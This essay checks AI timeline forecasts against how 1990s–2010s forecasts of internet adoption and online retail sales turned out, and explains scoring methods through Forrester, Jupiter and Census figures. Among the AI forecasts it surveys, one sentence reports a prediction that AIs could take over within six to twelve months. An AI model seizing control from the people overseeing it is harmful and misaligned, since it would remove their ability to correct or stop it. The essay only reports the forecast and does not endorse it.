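# What the record of internet, e-commerce and broadband forecasts says about AI timelines

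## Current AI timelines and the case for checking them against the internet

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Published timelines differ by more than twenty years, and governments, companies and workers have to plan before anyone knows which are right. One way to assess them is to check how forecasters did with an earlier promising technology, the internet. In the 1990s and 2000s, market research firms, banks, officials and journalists published internet forecasts with dates and numbers, and the outcomes are now known. If those forecasts erred mostly in one direction, that might be a reason to adjust current AI forecasts.

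Economists count the internet as a general-purpose technology, meaning that people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving long after its introduction, and it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard older example. Banks, shops, newspapers and factories all came to depend on the internet, home connections went from tens of thousands of bits per second to many millions, and search engines, online auctions and streaming video followed. Such a technology is hard to forecast because its value in ten years depends partly on inventions that nobody has thought of yet, and on how long people take to think of them.

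Forecasts about the internet from 1995, 1999 and 2002 were made in very different moods. The internet grew out of research networks of the 1960s and 1970s, but most of the public first encountered it after 1993, when a computing centre at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, the first popular web browser. Investors bid up the shares of internet companies until March 2000. By October 2002 the Nasdaq index, which included many of those companies, had lost more than three quarters of its value. The number of people using the internet kept growing throughout the crash, and during the 2000s households in rich countries moved from slow telephone connections to broadband.

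Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* alone holds more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people, all from 1990 to 1995. Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates collected them in a study of the period's media. Many express hopes and fears, which nobody can mark right or wrong without a quantity and a date, so the set of forecasts worth scoring is much smaller.

### What AI forecasters now expect

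Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI development, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. But it is hard to say when AI would count as transformative, so forecasters mostly predict dates for narrower milestones, and they don't all choose the same one.

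The most detailed of the short timelines comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, the group member with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

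A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the most to change their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Even under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%.

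A doubling may not sound like much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it is, in a chain of rough estimates:

- AI capability grows through two channels, more computing power and better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve by more than a factor of two for the total to double. (Where methods supply half of normal growth, they must go three times as fast; where they supply two thirds, two and a half times.) Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a factor of 2 to 3.
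- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and computing power stays on its old path, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, which gives 4 to 9.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. That brings Cotra to about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but such self-reports can be too high. Outsiders also cannot check the starting point, because the redactions in METR's public report cover most of the evidence its investigators found most informative.

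The same group's forecasts have also moved a lot, in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but a date that moves by years within twelve months doesn't warrant much confidence.

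*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives dates at the far end of the range. It surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert named 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

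People often quote those years without their condition. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year, assuming that it happens. The median probability was 80% in both groups. The experts' conditional forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. Combining medians across a panel this way is only approximate, but the expert forecast is clearly later than "AGI in 2050" suggests.

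Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 must come from differences between the milestones. AI could replace AI researchers well before it beat good lawyers, accountants and managers at nearly everything they do at a desk, and the institute's question adds a cost limit and a vote. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a 2025 survey of 421 people, half of whom expected "High-Level Machine Intelligence" by 2030. The survey defined this as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical work. This is a harder test than the institute's, yet respondents gave it an earlier date. They were mostly junior, and the organisers recruited them largely through social media and an AI newsletter, so the sample probably leans towards people who already expected fast progress.

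Timing also explains some of the gap. The institute's panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before METR's report, and forecasts since then have mostly moved to earlier dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues a little more cautiously that even if the doubling turns out to be a one-time jump, reasonable extrapolations allow AI that surpasses humanity in any cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029. All of these people were reacting to much the same evidence in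 the same few weeks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

### What a base rate could add

A base rate is how often, or by how much, something happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If somebody promises to renovate a kitchen in six weeks, we can judge the promise by looking at the plan for the work and at how long the neighbours' renovations took. The neighbours' renovation times are useful because they don't depend on whether the plan is any good.

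AI timelines could use evidence of that sort. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in its experts' forecasts into each expert's stated uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, and finds that each makes up roughly half. Averaging the experts' answers produces a date in the middle that few of them believe. Going through the arguments one at a time leads back to questions on which experts also disagree, such as how much research labour a doubling of progress requires.

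A base rate won't necessarily bring the forecasts closer together, though. Suppose, for illustration, that past technologies typically took twice as long to arrive as forecasters said. A forecast made in November 2026 for the end of 2027 would then slip to early 2029, while one made in spring 2026 for 2050 would slip to about 2074. The gap between them would grow from 23 years to 45, because the correction delays the short forecast by just over a year and the long one by about 24. Most people who bring up the dot-com bubble probably have the opposite effect in mind. If the old forecasts were too pessimistic instead, and technologies arrived in half the stated time, 2050 would become 2038. So the direction and size of the error both matter, as does whether it grows with the length of the forecast, and the claim that "people always overhype technology" doesn't settle any of these questions.

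One weakness of the method is that somebody has to choose the reference class. The internet is one technology, and its thousands of forecasts are far from independent trials, because the same boom and crash affected many of them.

### Timing, winners and impact

People who say that the internet forecasts were wrong, or right, often have different forecasts in mind. Some forecasts were about timing (when something would happen), some about winners (which companies or products would come out ahead), and some about impact (how much the economy and society would change). An investor in 1999 could have correctly predicted that most people would one day shop online, yet expected it several years too early and been wrong about every company in the portfolio. Whether that investor overestimated the internet depends on which of these forecasts is meant.

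AI forecasts divide in the same way. The dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher are timing forecasts, and a bet on which company will build one first is a forecast about winners. For impact, the Forecasting Research Institute used a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking by 2040 with electricity, the "technology of the century", and another 35% chance of ranking higher, at the level of agriculture or above. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a roughly 20% chance that AGI will exist by 2039. The difference between averages and medians may explain part of the gap, but some panelists seem to think that AI could change the world on the scale of agriculture before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. A record of errors about timing doesn't automatically apply to such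 a forecast of impact.

The distinction between capability and adoption forecasts matters even more for the comparison. A capability forecast predicts when a technology will be able to do something. An adoption forecast predicts how many people or firms will use an existing technology, or how much they will spend on it. Most of the numerical internet forecasts were adoption forecasts. By the end of 1995 a person with a modem could already buy a book online, but it was unclear how many people would. The AI timelines are mainly capability forecasts, although the institute's definition of AGI includes some adoption because it requires a commercial product within a price limit.

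The same people can forecast AI capability well and its adoption poorly. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median respondent expected AI to score 40% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey explains only a small part of that gap. Respondents did worse on some of the other benchmarks, and this was one survey covering one year. Adoption depends on prices, habits and, for the internet, laying cable, while capability depends on research. So the internet record may be a decent guide to how fast firms adopt AI but a poor guide to when anyone builds a Superhuman AI Researcher.

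### Three possible answers

One answer is to discount AI forecasts, expecting milestones to come later or effects to be smaller than forecasters say. Anyone who remembers the dot-com crash of 2000 can see the appeal, but people can also reach this view without considering the internet. For example, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI which improves AI will set off rapid, runaway progress. Short timelines depend heavily on that idea. Naam was writing in September, before METR's report.

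Others argue that AI forecasts need no discount. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they said would take six months took six to 18. On that evidence, routinely pushing AI forecasts back would have made most of them less accurate. However, 18 months is a short record, and it covers only steps towards the big milestones.

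One reason to reject the comparison is that AI now does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, whereas the internet only helped engineers work together. Cotra writes that if the resulting acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. We can't test that against records of how quickly households bought modems. People disagree about whether this difference is big enough to put AI in a class of its own. But anyone who rejects the comparison can't consistently cite either the dot-com crash as a warning about AI or the internet's later success as a reason to ignore the sceptics.

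## How to score an old forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a predicted quantity, a target date, and a reliable figure for what happened. The error can be measured as how far off the predicted quantity was on that date, or as how early or late that quantity was reached.

### Ratios and delays

The forecast ratio measures the error in quantity:

forecast ratio = forecast value / actual value

If a firm predicts 20 million subscribers and 10 million sign up, the ratio of forecast to outcome is 2, an over-prediction. If it had predicted 5 million, the ratio would be 0.5, an under-prediction.

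Ratios are easy to read, but they mislead anyone who averages them. The two forecasts above missed by the same factor in opposite directions, yet their average ratio is 1.25, which looks like a habit of predicting too much. Percentage errors have the same fault. The high forecast is off by +100% and the low one by only −50%, and no low forecast can ever do worse than −100%. Taking the natural logarithm of the ratio fixes this:

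log error = ln(forecast value / actual value)

Predicting double now scores +0.69 and predicting half scores −0.69, so the two cancel. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018), a survey of error measures, lists this symmetry among the measure's useful properties. The choice of error measure can change which forecasting method ranks first. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared several methods on simulated data. On one kind of data, a very simple rule ranked first by percentage error, but a different method ranked first when the same forecasts were scored by another measure.

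The median log error of a set of forecasts shows the bias, meaning the direction in which forecasters usually missed and by how much. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends it for that purpose. The typical size of the log errors, ignoring sign, shows the spread. Two firms could both have no bias even though one is usually within 10% of the actual figure and the other is usually off by a factor of three.

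The delay ratio measures the error in the date:

delay ratio = (year the level arrived − year of issue) / (year named − year of issue)

Suppose a 1996 forecast said that half of all homes would own some device by 2000, and it took until 2004. The delay ratio is the actual eight years divided by the predicted four, or 2. If ownership reaches half early, the ratio is below 1. If it never reaches half, there is no ratio, and dropping such cases without saying so makes forecasters look more punctual than they were.

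### Probabilities

Neither measure works for a forecast such as "70% likely by 2000". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasters that people now use for all sorts of questions. For yes-or-no events, its usual form is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − x)²

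Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Take a forecaster who made two predictions:

- 90% for an event that happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 60% for an event that didn't happen: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The Brier score is the average, 0.185. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, so this forecaster did a bit better.

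With many such forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Events that a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. But most internet forecasts were single numbers without a probability or range. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found the same problem in old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Most of the forecasters gave little or no sign of how confident they were, which makes them hard to grade, because a forecaster who is right half the time should score much worse for claiming 90% confidence than for claiming 50%.

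So we can measure bias and spread from the internet record, but not calibration in the strict sense. The nearest substitute is to treat each forecast as a median and check whether about half the outcomes fell above their forecasts. This tests calibration only at the median, and it assumes that the forecasters meant their numbers as medians, when they may have meant the most likely value or a planning figure for clients. The spread still shows how wide a range the forecasters would have needed in order to be right most of the time.

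### A worked case: online shopping in 2003

Forrester Research is an American market research firm whose forecasts of online shopping often appeared in the press. In August 2000, *Online sales on the rise* (Richtmyer, 2000) reported that the firm expected US consumers to spend $143.8 billion online in 2003, about 3.7 times the $38.8 billion it expected for 2000.

The actual value is less clear. In a later press release Forrester gave $95.7 billion for 2003, which makes the forecast ratio 1.5. But the $95.7 billion looks more like an estimate than a final count, because it nearly matches the $96 billion that Forrester and Shop.org, an association of online retailers, had projected during the year. According to the Associated Press' *Sales Jump 51% at Online Retailers*, the two organisations' survey of 150 retailers later put the 2003 total at $114 billion, which lowers the ratio to 1.26.

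The government's figure is much smaller. The Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* series totals $55.7 billion for the four quarters of 2003, which gives a ratio of 2.6. The Register (2004) reported a first estimate of $54.9 billion, so revisions make little difference here.

| Figure used for 2003 | Billions of dollars | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, Shop.org/Forrester survey, with travel | 114 | 1.26 | +0.23 |
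| Forrester, apparently an estimate | 95.7 | 1.50 | +0.41 |
| Census Bureau, without travel | 55.7 | 2.58 | +0.95 |

All three ratios are above 1, so Forrester's forecast was too high whichever figure we use. But the error is 26% with one figure and 158% with another.

Most of the difference comes from what each organisation counted as online retail. Forrester included airline tickets, hotel rooms and car rentals, according to the comparison of research firms in eMarketer's *eCommerce* (2001). The Census Bureau left out online travel services, financial brokers and ticket agencies, according to its *Retail E-Commerce Sales in Second Quarter 2004 Were $15.7 Billion* (2004). The ratio of 2.6 therefore comes from dividing a forecast that includes travel by an outcome that doesn't.

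Travel accounts for roughly $42 billion of the $58 billion gap between the survey and the official figure for 2003. Forrester published 2004 totals with and without travel, and both had grown by 23.8%, which implies 2003 totals of about $114 billion and $72 billion. The remaining $16 billion must come from other differences in categories and methods. For instance, Forrester's list included event tickets, and the Census Bureau surveyed about 11,000 firms, compared with 150 in the survey.

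If travel made up the same 37% of the forecast as it did of the outcome, the forecast without travel was very roughly $91 billion, or 1.6 times the official figure. The survey's ratio of 1.26 is a more direct like-for-like comparison, but it comes from Forrester, which made the forecast. It may also be a little low, because Forrester's later list of categories included cars, which one of its earlier forecasts had left out. The forecast seems to have been about 1.3 to 1.6 times the outcome. Most of the excess in the 2.6 ratio comes from travel, which the forecast included and the official figure did not.

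The delay ratio depends just as much on the definition. The forecast, made in 2000, was that sales would reach $143.8 billion in 2003. By Forrester's own count, sales were $141.4 billion in 2004 and $176.4 billion in 2005. Interpolating between those years puts the arrival just over four years after the forecast, for a delay ratio of about 1.4. In the official series, sales were just below the forecast level in 2009 and above it in 2010, so the delay ratio is about 3.

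The errors in quantity and date are connected through the growth rate:

years late ≈ ln(forecast ratio) / ln(1 + g)

where g is annual growth after the date named. Forrester's series grew by about 24% a year, so its error of 1.26 was worth about one year. The official series grew by about 17% a year up to 2009, and an error of 2.58 took about six years to make up. This is why a forecast for something that grows very fast can be badly wrong about the quantity and only slightly wrong about the date. If sales had doubled every year, even a ratio of 2.58 would have meant a delay of less than a year and a half.

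Whether a forecast was too high or too low can depend on the definition used to score it, though. In autumn 2000 Jupiter, Forrester's main rival, forecast $71 billion for 2003 without travel, according to eMarketer. That was 27% above the official figure but almost exactly equal to Forrester's count without travel. A careless scorer who used the $114 billion count would conclude that Jupiter had predicted far too little. Forrester's own forecast was too high by all of these definitions, because it exceeded even the broadest count. Definitions also explain part of the range in the 2003 forecasts that eMarketer collected, from $64 billion to $419 billion, since the firm with the highest forecast counted categories such as insurance and adult entertainment that most others left out.

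Even with a fixed definition, the scorer has to decide which forecast to score, because Forrester kept changing its number for 2003. Internet News' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* reported the firm's 1998 forecast. Another Forrester release from 2000, *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales*, predicted $154 billion for purchases made on PCs alone. In May 2003, *Online Sales Soared 48% Last Year* (Leon, 2003) reported a lower projection of about $96 billion. The ratios of Forrester's forecasts to the survey's $114 billion are 0.95 for 1998, 1.26 and 1.35 for the two from 2000, and 0.84 for 2003. Differences in categories make the comparison inexact, but the earliest forecast was apparently the closest. The same firm can look too bold or too cautious depending on which press release the scorer finds.

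It can also be unclear when a forecast was issued. An undated Forrester release about e-commerce software, apparently from before August 2000, already included the $144 billion figure for 2003. If the forecast dates from 1999, the lead time was four years and the delay ratios fall to about 1.3 and 2.5.

### Statements nobody can mark

Unlike Forrester's forecast, most predictions about the early internet didn't include a number, as researchers at Elon University found in 2002. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani catalogued 244 predictive statements from 1993 to 1995 with the help of a group of students. They searched *The New York Times*, *Wired* and other newspapers and magazines, and added *Being Digital*, a popular book by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT. They modelled their work on a study of 186 old predictions about the telephone by the communications scholar Ithiel de Sola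 Pool. For each statement they recorded who made it, what field it concerned, and whether it was about how people would use the internet, how society would change, or both.

They declined to grade the statements as right or wrong, writing that most were phrased in a way "that would make them impossible to measure". *Time* magazine's board of economists, for example, predicted that the internet would "transform nearly everything, mostly for good". Negroponte predicted that people would send software agents out to assemble a personal electronic newspaper. Some people did, but he hadn't said how many would have to do it for the prediction to be correct. Predictions with dates can have the same problem. An engineer told *Wired* that living without the net in 2015 would be like living without electricity, and it is hard to think of a measurement that would test that.

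Vague wording also makes older forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people, so whether it passes will depend on how friendly the grader is.

The only honest option is to leave out the vague statements, but this skews the record. Book and Frontani note that the few people who attached times and numbers to their predictions took a risk, because others could check them later. Market research firms did this constantly because they sold numbers. A scored record of internet forecasts therefore mostly shows how well analysts predicted sales and users, and much less about how well people predicted the internet's effects on schools or democracy.

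### Lists of famous mistakes

In 1999 the journalist Evan Schwartz compared specific numerical forecasts with results in "The Five Worst Predictions of the Internet Age", an article for *Context* magazine. One entry, preserved by Elon University, covers 1995 forecasts of consumer e-commerce in 1998. Jupiter had projected $3.1 billion and Forrester $2.3 billion, but Schwartz put the actual figure at more than $13 billion. The ratios of forecast to result are about 0.24 and 0.18. In another entry, Schwartz faulted Forrester for also forecasting far too few internet users.

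These errors are real and large, but we can't calculate a base rate from them. Suppose that half of a hundred forecasts were too high and half too low. The five lowest would all be under-predictions, and a reader who saw only those five would conclude that forecasters always underestimate. Schwartz was also writing in 1999, so he could only judge forecasts that had already come due, during a boom when almost everything online was growing faster than expected. Somebody who drew up the same list in 2004 could have checked forecasts for 2003 too, and would have had plenty of over-predictions to choose from.

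Schwartz's "real number" is also uncertain. The magazine Business 2.0 put online sales in 1998 at just over $8 billion, which would raise the two ratios to about 0.39 and 0.29. eMarketer notes that the government only began measuring online retail in the autumn of 1999, so no official figure can settle the question. Both forecasts were much too low on either figure, but the size of the error again depends on which count we use.

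Later lists are no more representative. *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet* (Tait, 2016) begins with Clifford Stoll's 1995 claim in *Newsweek* that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. The prediction is memorable because the internet succeeded. Muehlhauser finds similar selection in the argument about long-range forecasting, where believers list forecasts that look prescient and skeptics list failures.

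Even a large database can include forecasts that were selected for being wrong. Elon University's predictions database has entries for the e-commerce forecasts and the forecast of users, both taken from Schwartz's article. The entries are dated 1 January 1995, but they are there because Schwartz picked them out four years later for being wrong. Counting the database's hits and misses would treat that selection as evidence of how often forecasts fail.

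Estimating a base rate requires a scored retrospective, a study that compares dated past forecasts with outcomes by a stated rule. Book and Frontani had a rule for finding statements but didn't grade them, and Schwartz selected his cases by the grades he gave them.

### Forecasters as graders, and as participants

The firms that made the forecasts often supplied the results too. When the Shop.org/Forrester survey found $114 billion of online sales in 2003, the Associated Press called the growth "better-than-expected" because it beat forecasts of $96 billion. That projection dated from May 2003, when more than a third of the year was already over. The story didn't mention that Forrester had forecast $143.8 billion three years earlier. Whether the firm was too cautious or too bold depends on which forecast is scored.

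This needn't be dishonest, since analysts should update their forecasts and clients care most about the newest one. But as a result, a firm's own account of its record usually covers its easiest predictions. Many forecasters never check their predictions. Muehlhauser found that even for the most prominent long-range studies, the people who made or funded them seem not to have checked the results.

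When firms do discuss their misses, they tend to attribute them to something outside the model. In 2000, Forrester and Jupiter both told Richtmyer why their 1997 forecasts had been too low. Forrester's analyst pointed to the collapse in the price of computers and internet access. Jupiter's pointed to heavy marketing by internet companies, and sensibly warned that it might not last and that growth could slow. A score has to count these errors in full, even though both explanations are plausible, because future forecasts will run into surprises too and the main reason to collect past errors is to learn how large such surprises usually are.

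Forecasts are also hard to score because they can change what they predict. In November 1998 Jupiter forecast that online holiday shopping would top $2.3 billion. Business 2.0 wrote that this seemed to alert the public and the media to the web's potential, and sales then beat the forecast. If the publicity brought in shoppers, the forecast helped cause those sales. Low forecasts could have the opposite effect. Schwartz complained, in the entry kept by Elon University, that low estimates of internet users let companies think they could safely wait before going online.

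The evidence for these effects is mostly journalists' impressions at the time, and one press release is unlikely to have produced a whole shopping season. Forecasts seem more likely to have mattered collectively, by persuading investors and retailers to spend money, which is close to what Jupiter's analyst said about marketing. A forecast ratio can't separate foresight from this influence, so a good score is weaker evidence of skill for a famous forecast than for one that hardly anybody read.

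## Forecasts of online shopping and online business trade

Forrester repeatedly published forecasts of US online retail sales between 1997 and 2016, usually for four or five years ahead. Jupiter and a few other firms did the same less regularly. With seventeen forecasts rather than one, we can check whether the errors ran in one direction and whether the forecasters learned from them.

The Census Bureau's quarterly series on online retail is the best check on forecasts of online shopping, because the bureau had no forecast of its own to defend and has published figures for every quarter since the end of 1999. They add up to $27.2 billion for 2000, the first full year, and $554.0 billion for 2019. Neither the series nor the forecasts adjust for inflation, so they can be compared directly. The bureau revises its figures, so a forecast that missed by 5% was about as good as an exact one. The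 U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* put online retail in that year at $71 billion, and its *E-commerce 2005* raised that figure to $76 billion, while the current series gives $70.3 billion.

### Seventeen retail forecasts

The table compares the forecasts with the Census totals. The delay ratios use only the year each forecast was issued and interpolate between annual totals. The last column gives the forecasting firm's own later figure for the target year, where one exists.

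| Firm | Issued | For | Forecast ($bn) | Census total ($bn) | Forecast ratio | Delay ratio | Firm's own later figure ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 1997 | 2000 | 7.2 | 27.2 | 0.27 | below 1 | 44.8 |
| Jupiter | 1997 | 2000 | 15.6 | 27.2 | 0.57 | below 1 | 28 |
| Forrester | 1998 | 2003 | 108 | 55.7 | 1.94 | 1.6 | 114 |
| Forrester | 1999 | 2004 | 184 | 70.3 | 2.62 | 2.3 | 141.4 |
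| Forrester | Aug 2000 | 2003 | 143.8 | 55.7 | 2.58 | 3.0 | 114 |
| Jupiter | Aug 2000 | 2003 | 86.3 | 55.7 | 1.55 | 1.6 | – |
| Forrester | late 2000 | 2005 | 269 | 88.8 | 3.03 | 2.7 | 176.4 |
| Forrester | 2003 | 2008 | 229.9 | 138.1 | 1.67 | 1.8 | 141.3* |
| Forrester | 2005 | 2010 | 329 | 167.0 | 1.97 | 2.0 | about 175* |
| Forrester | 2008 | 2012 | 334.7 | 227.5 | 1.47 | 1.8 | – |
| Jupiter | 2008 | 2012 | 215 | 227.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | – |
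| Forrester | 2010 | 2014 | 248.7 | 291.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 | – |
| Forrester | 2011 | 2015 | 279 | 331.5 | 0.84 | 0.7 | 338.1 |
| Forrester | 2012 | 2016 | 327 | 377.0 | 0.87 | 0.7 | 372.5 |
| Forrester | 2013 | 2017 | 370 | 435.5 | 0.85 | 0.7 | – |
| Forrester | 2015 | 2019 | 480 | 554.0 | 0.87 | 0.7 | – |
| Forrester | 2016 | 2020 (pandemic) | 530.6 | 784.6 | 0.68 | 0.7 | – |

*This figure apparently excludes travel, cars and prescription drugs, so it is not comparable with the forecast. The firms' own figures for 2000 and 2016 are estimates they each made in the same year.

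The forecasts of 1997 and August 2000 come from Richtmyer, and the 1999 forecast comes from InternetNews' *Study*. Digital Commerce 360 reported Forrester's 2008 forecast, and HispanicAd's *US Retail E-Commerce set for Growth* (2008) reported it alongside Jupiter's. The 2010s forecasts come from Digital Commerce 360, the Benton Institute's *Online-Retail Spending at $200 Billion Annually and Growing*, and three Forrester pages, *More Double-Digit Growth Ahead For Online Retail In US And Western Europe*, *US Online Retail Sales To Reach $370 Billion By 2017* and *Online Retail Sales To Top $480 Billion By 2019*. Several of these pages are undated, so their issue years are inferred from the years they discuss. APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester* (2015) confirms that the forecast for 2019 was issued in April 2015, and The Paypers' *Amazon makes up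 60% of US online sales growth in 2015* (2016) dates the forecast for 2020 to early May 2016.

Compared with the Census totals, the 1997 forecasts were far too low, every Forrester forecast from 1998 to 2008 was too high, and every one from 2010 onwards was too low. The median forecast ratio is 0.95, a log error of about −0.05, but it is close to 1 only because the high and low forecasts roughly balance. Only one of the seventeen forecasts came within 10% of the outcome, and a typical miss was by a factor of about 1.5. The balance would not have helped a retailer in 2000, when every new forecast was too high.

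The table's seventeen rows also provide less evidence than seventeen independent forecasts would, because fourteen come from Forrester, which probably built each forecast by adjusting the last. The $143.8 billion figure for 2003, whose issue date is uncertain, may belong to the same 1999 forecast as the $184 billion figure for 2004.

The forecasts of the 2010s were all too low in nearly the same way. Forrester forecast a level of sales four years ahead, and sales reached it in a little under three. The pandemic doesn't explain this, even in the last row, because sales passed the $530.6 billion forecast for 2020, reported by Digital Commerce 360, in 2019. When shops closed in 2020, online sales jumped by 42%, which no forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have allowed for. If sales had grown by 12% again, as in 2019, the total would have been about $620 billion and the forecast ratio 0.86, in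 line with the rest of the decade.

### How much of the error came from definitions

The high ratios in the middle of the table deserve more suspicion, because Forrester included travel in its forecasts until at least 2005 and the Census Bureau leaves it out. This difference explained most of the apparent error in the 2003 forecast. In 2005, Forrester forecast online sales of $329 billion for 2010, including $119 billion for travel. Excluding travel lowers the forecast to $210 billion, the forecast ratio from 1.97 to 1.26, and the delay ratio from 2.0 to 1.3.

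Whether the forecast made in 2003 was too high or too low depends on how online sales are defined. Forrester predicted $229.9 billion for 2008, a level the Census series didn't reach until 2013. But by 2006 Forrester expected $211.4 billion for that year, including about $73 billion of travel. Its count for 2007 was $175 billion without travel. Even if travel sales hadn't grown since 2006, the 2007 total would have been about $248 billion, so by Forrester's own count sales passed the forecast level roughly a year early.

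Using Forrester's own figures doesn't easily solve this problem, though, because the firm changed what it counted. In early 2008 it put the previous year's sales at $175 billion. A year later, Post & Parcel's *Online retail growth slowing to 11% in 2009* reported Forrester's figure for 2008 as $141 billion, 13% more than the year before. That implies only about $125 billion for 2007, some $50 billion less than the earlier figure. Cars explain part of the difference, since Forrester included $19.3 billion of car sales in its expectations for 2008 and later left cars out. The rest must come from other categories, such as prescription drugs, or from better estimates.

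Comparing growth rates avoids much of the problem of differing definitions. If a firm's count is always 1.5 times the official one, both grow at the same rate. The comparison works less well if the extra categories grow faster or slower than the rest, but it is much fairer than dividing a total that includes travel by one that excludes it. The table below compares the annual growth each forecast implied, from the firm's own starting figure, with growth in the Census series over the same years.

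| Firm | Issued | Years | Growth forecast (% a year) | Census growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Aug 2000 | 2000–03 | 55 | 27 |
| Jupiter | Aug 2000 | 2000–03 | 46 | 27 |
| Forrester | late 2000 | 2000–05 | 43 | 27 |
| Forrester | 2003 | 2003–08 | 19 | 20 |
| Forrester | 2005 | 2005–10 | 14 | 13 |
| Forrester | 2008 | 2007–12 | 14 | 11 |
| Jupiter | 2008 | 2007–12 | 11 | 11 |
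| Forrester | 2010 | 2009–14 | 10 | 16 |
| Forrester | 2011 | 2010–15 | 10 | 15 |
| Forrester | 2012 | 2011–16 | 10 | 14 |
| Forrester | 2013 | 2013–17 | 9 | 14 |
| Forrester | 2015 | 2015–19 | 9 | 14 |

The decade of over-prediction mostly disappears. Forecasters in 2000 expected growth about twice as fast as it turned out, which was a mistake on any definition, but by 2003 Forrester had the growth rate almost exactly right. The low forecasts of the 2010s were still too low. Forrester's starting figure for 2009 was $155.2 billion, higher than the official $142.0 billion, yet its forecast for 2014 was below the official total.

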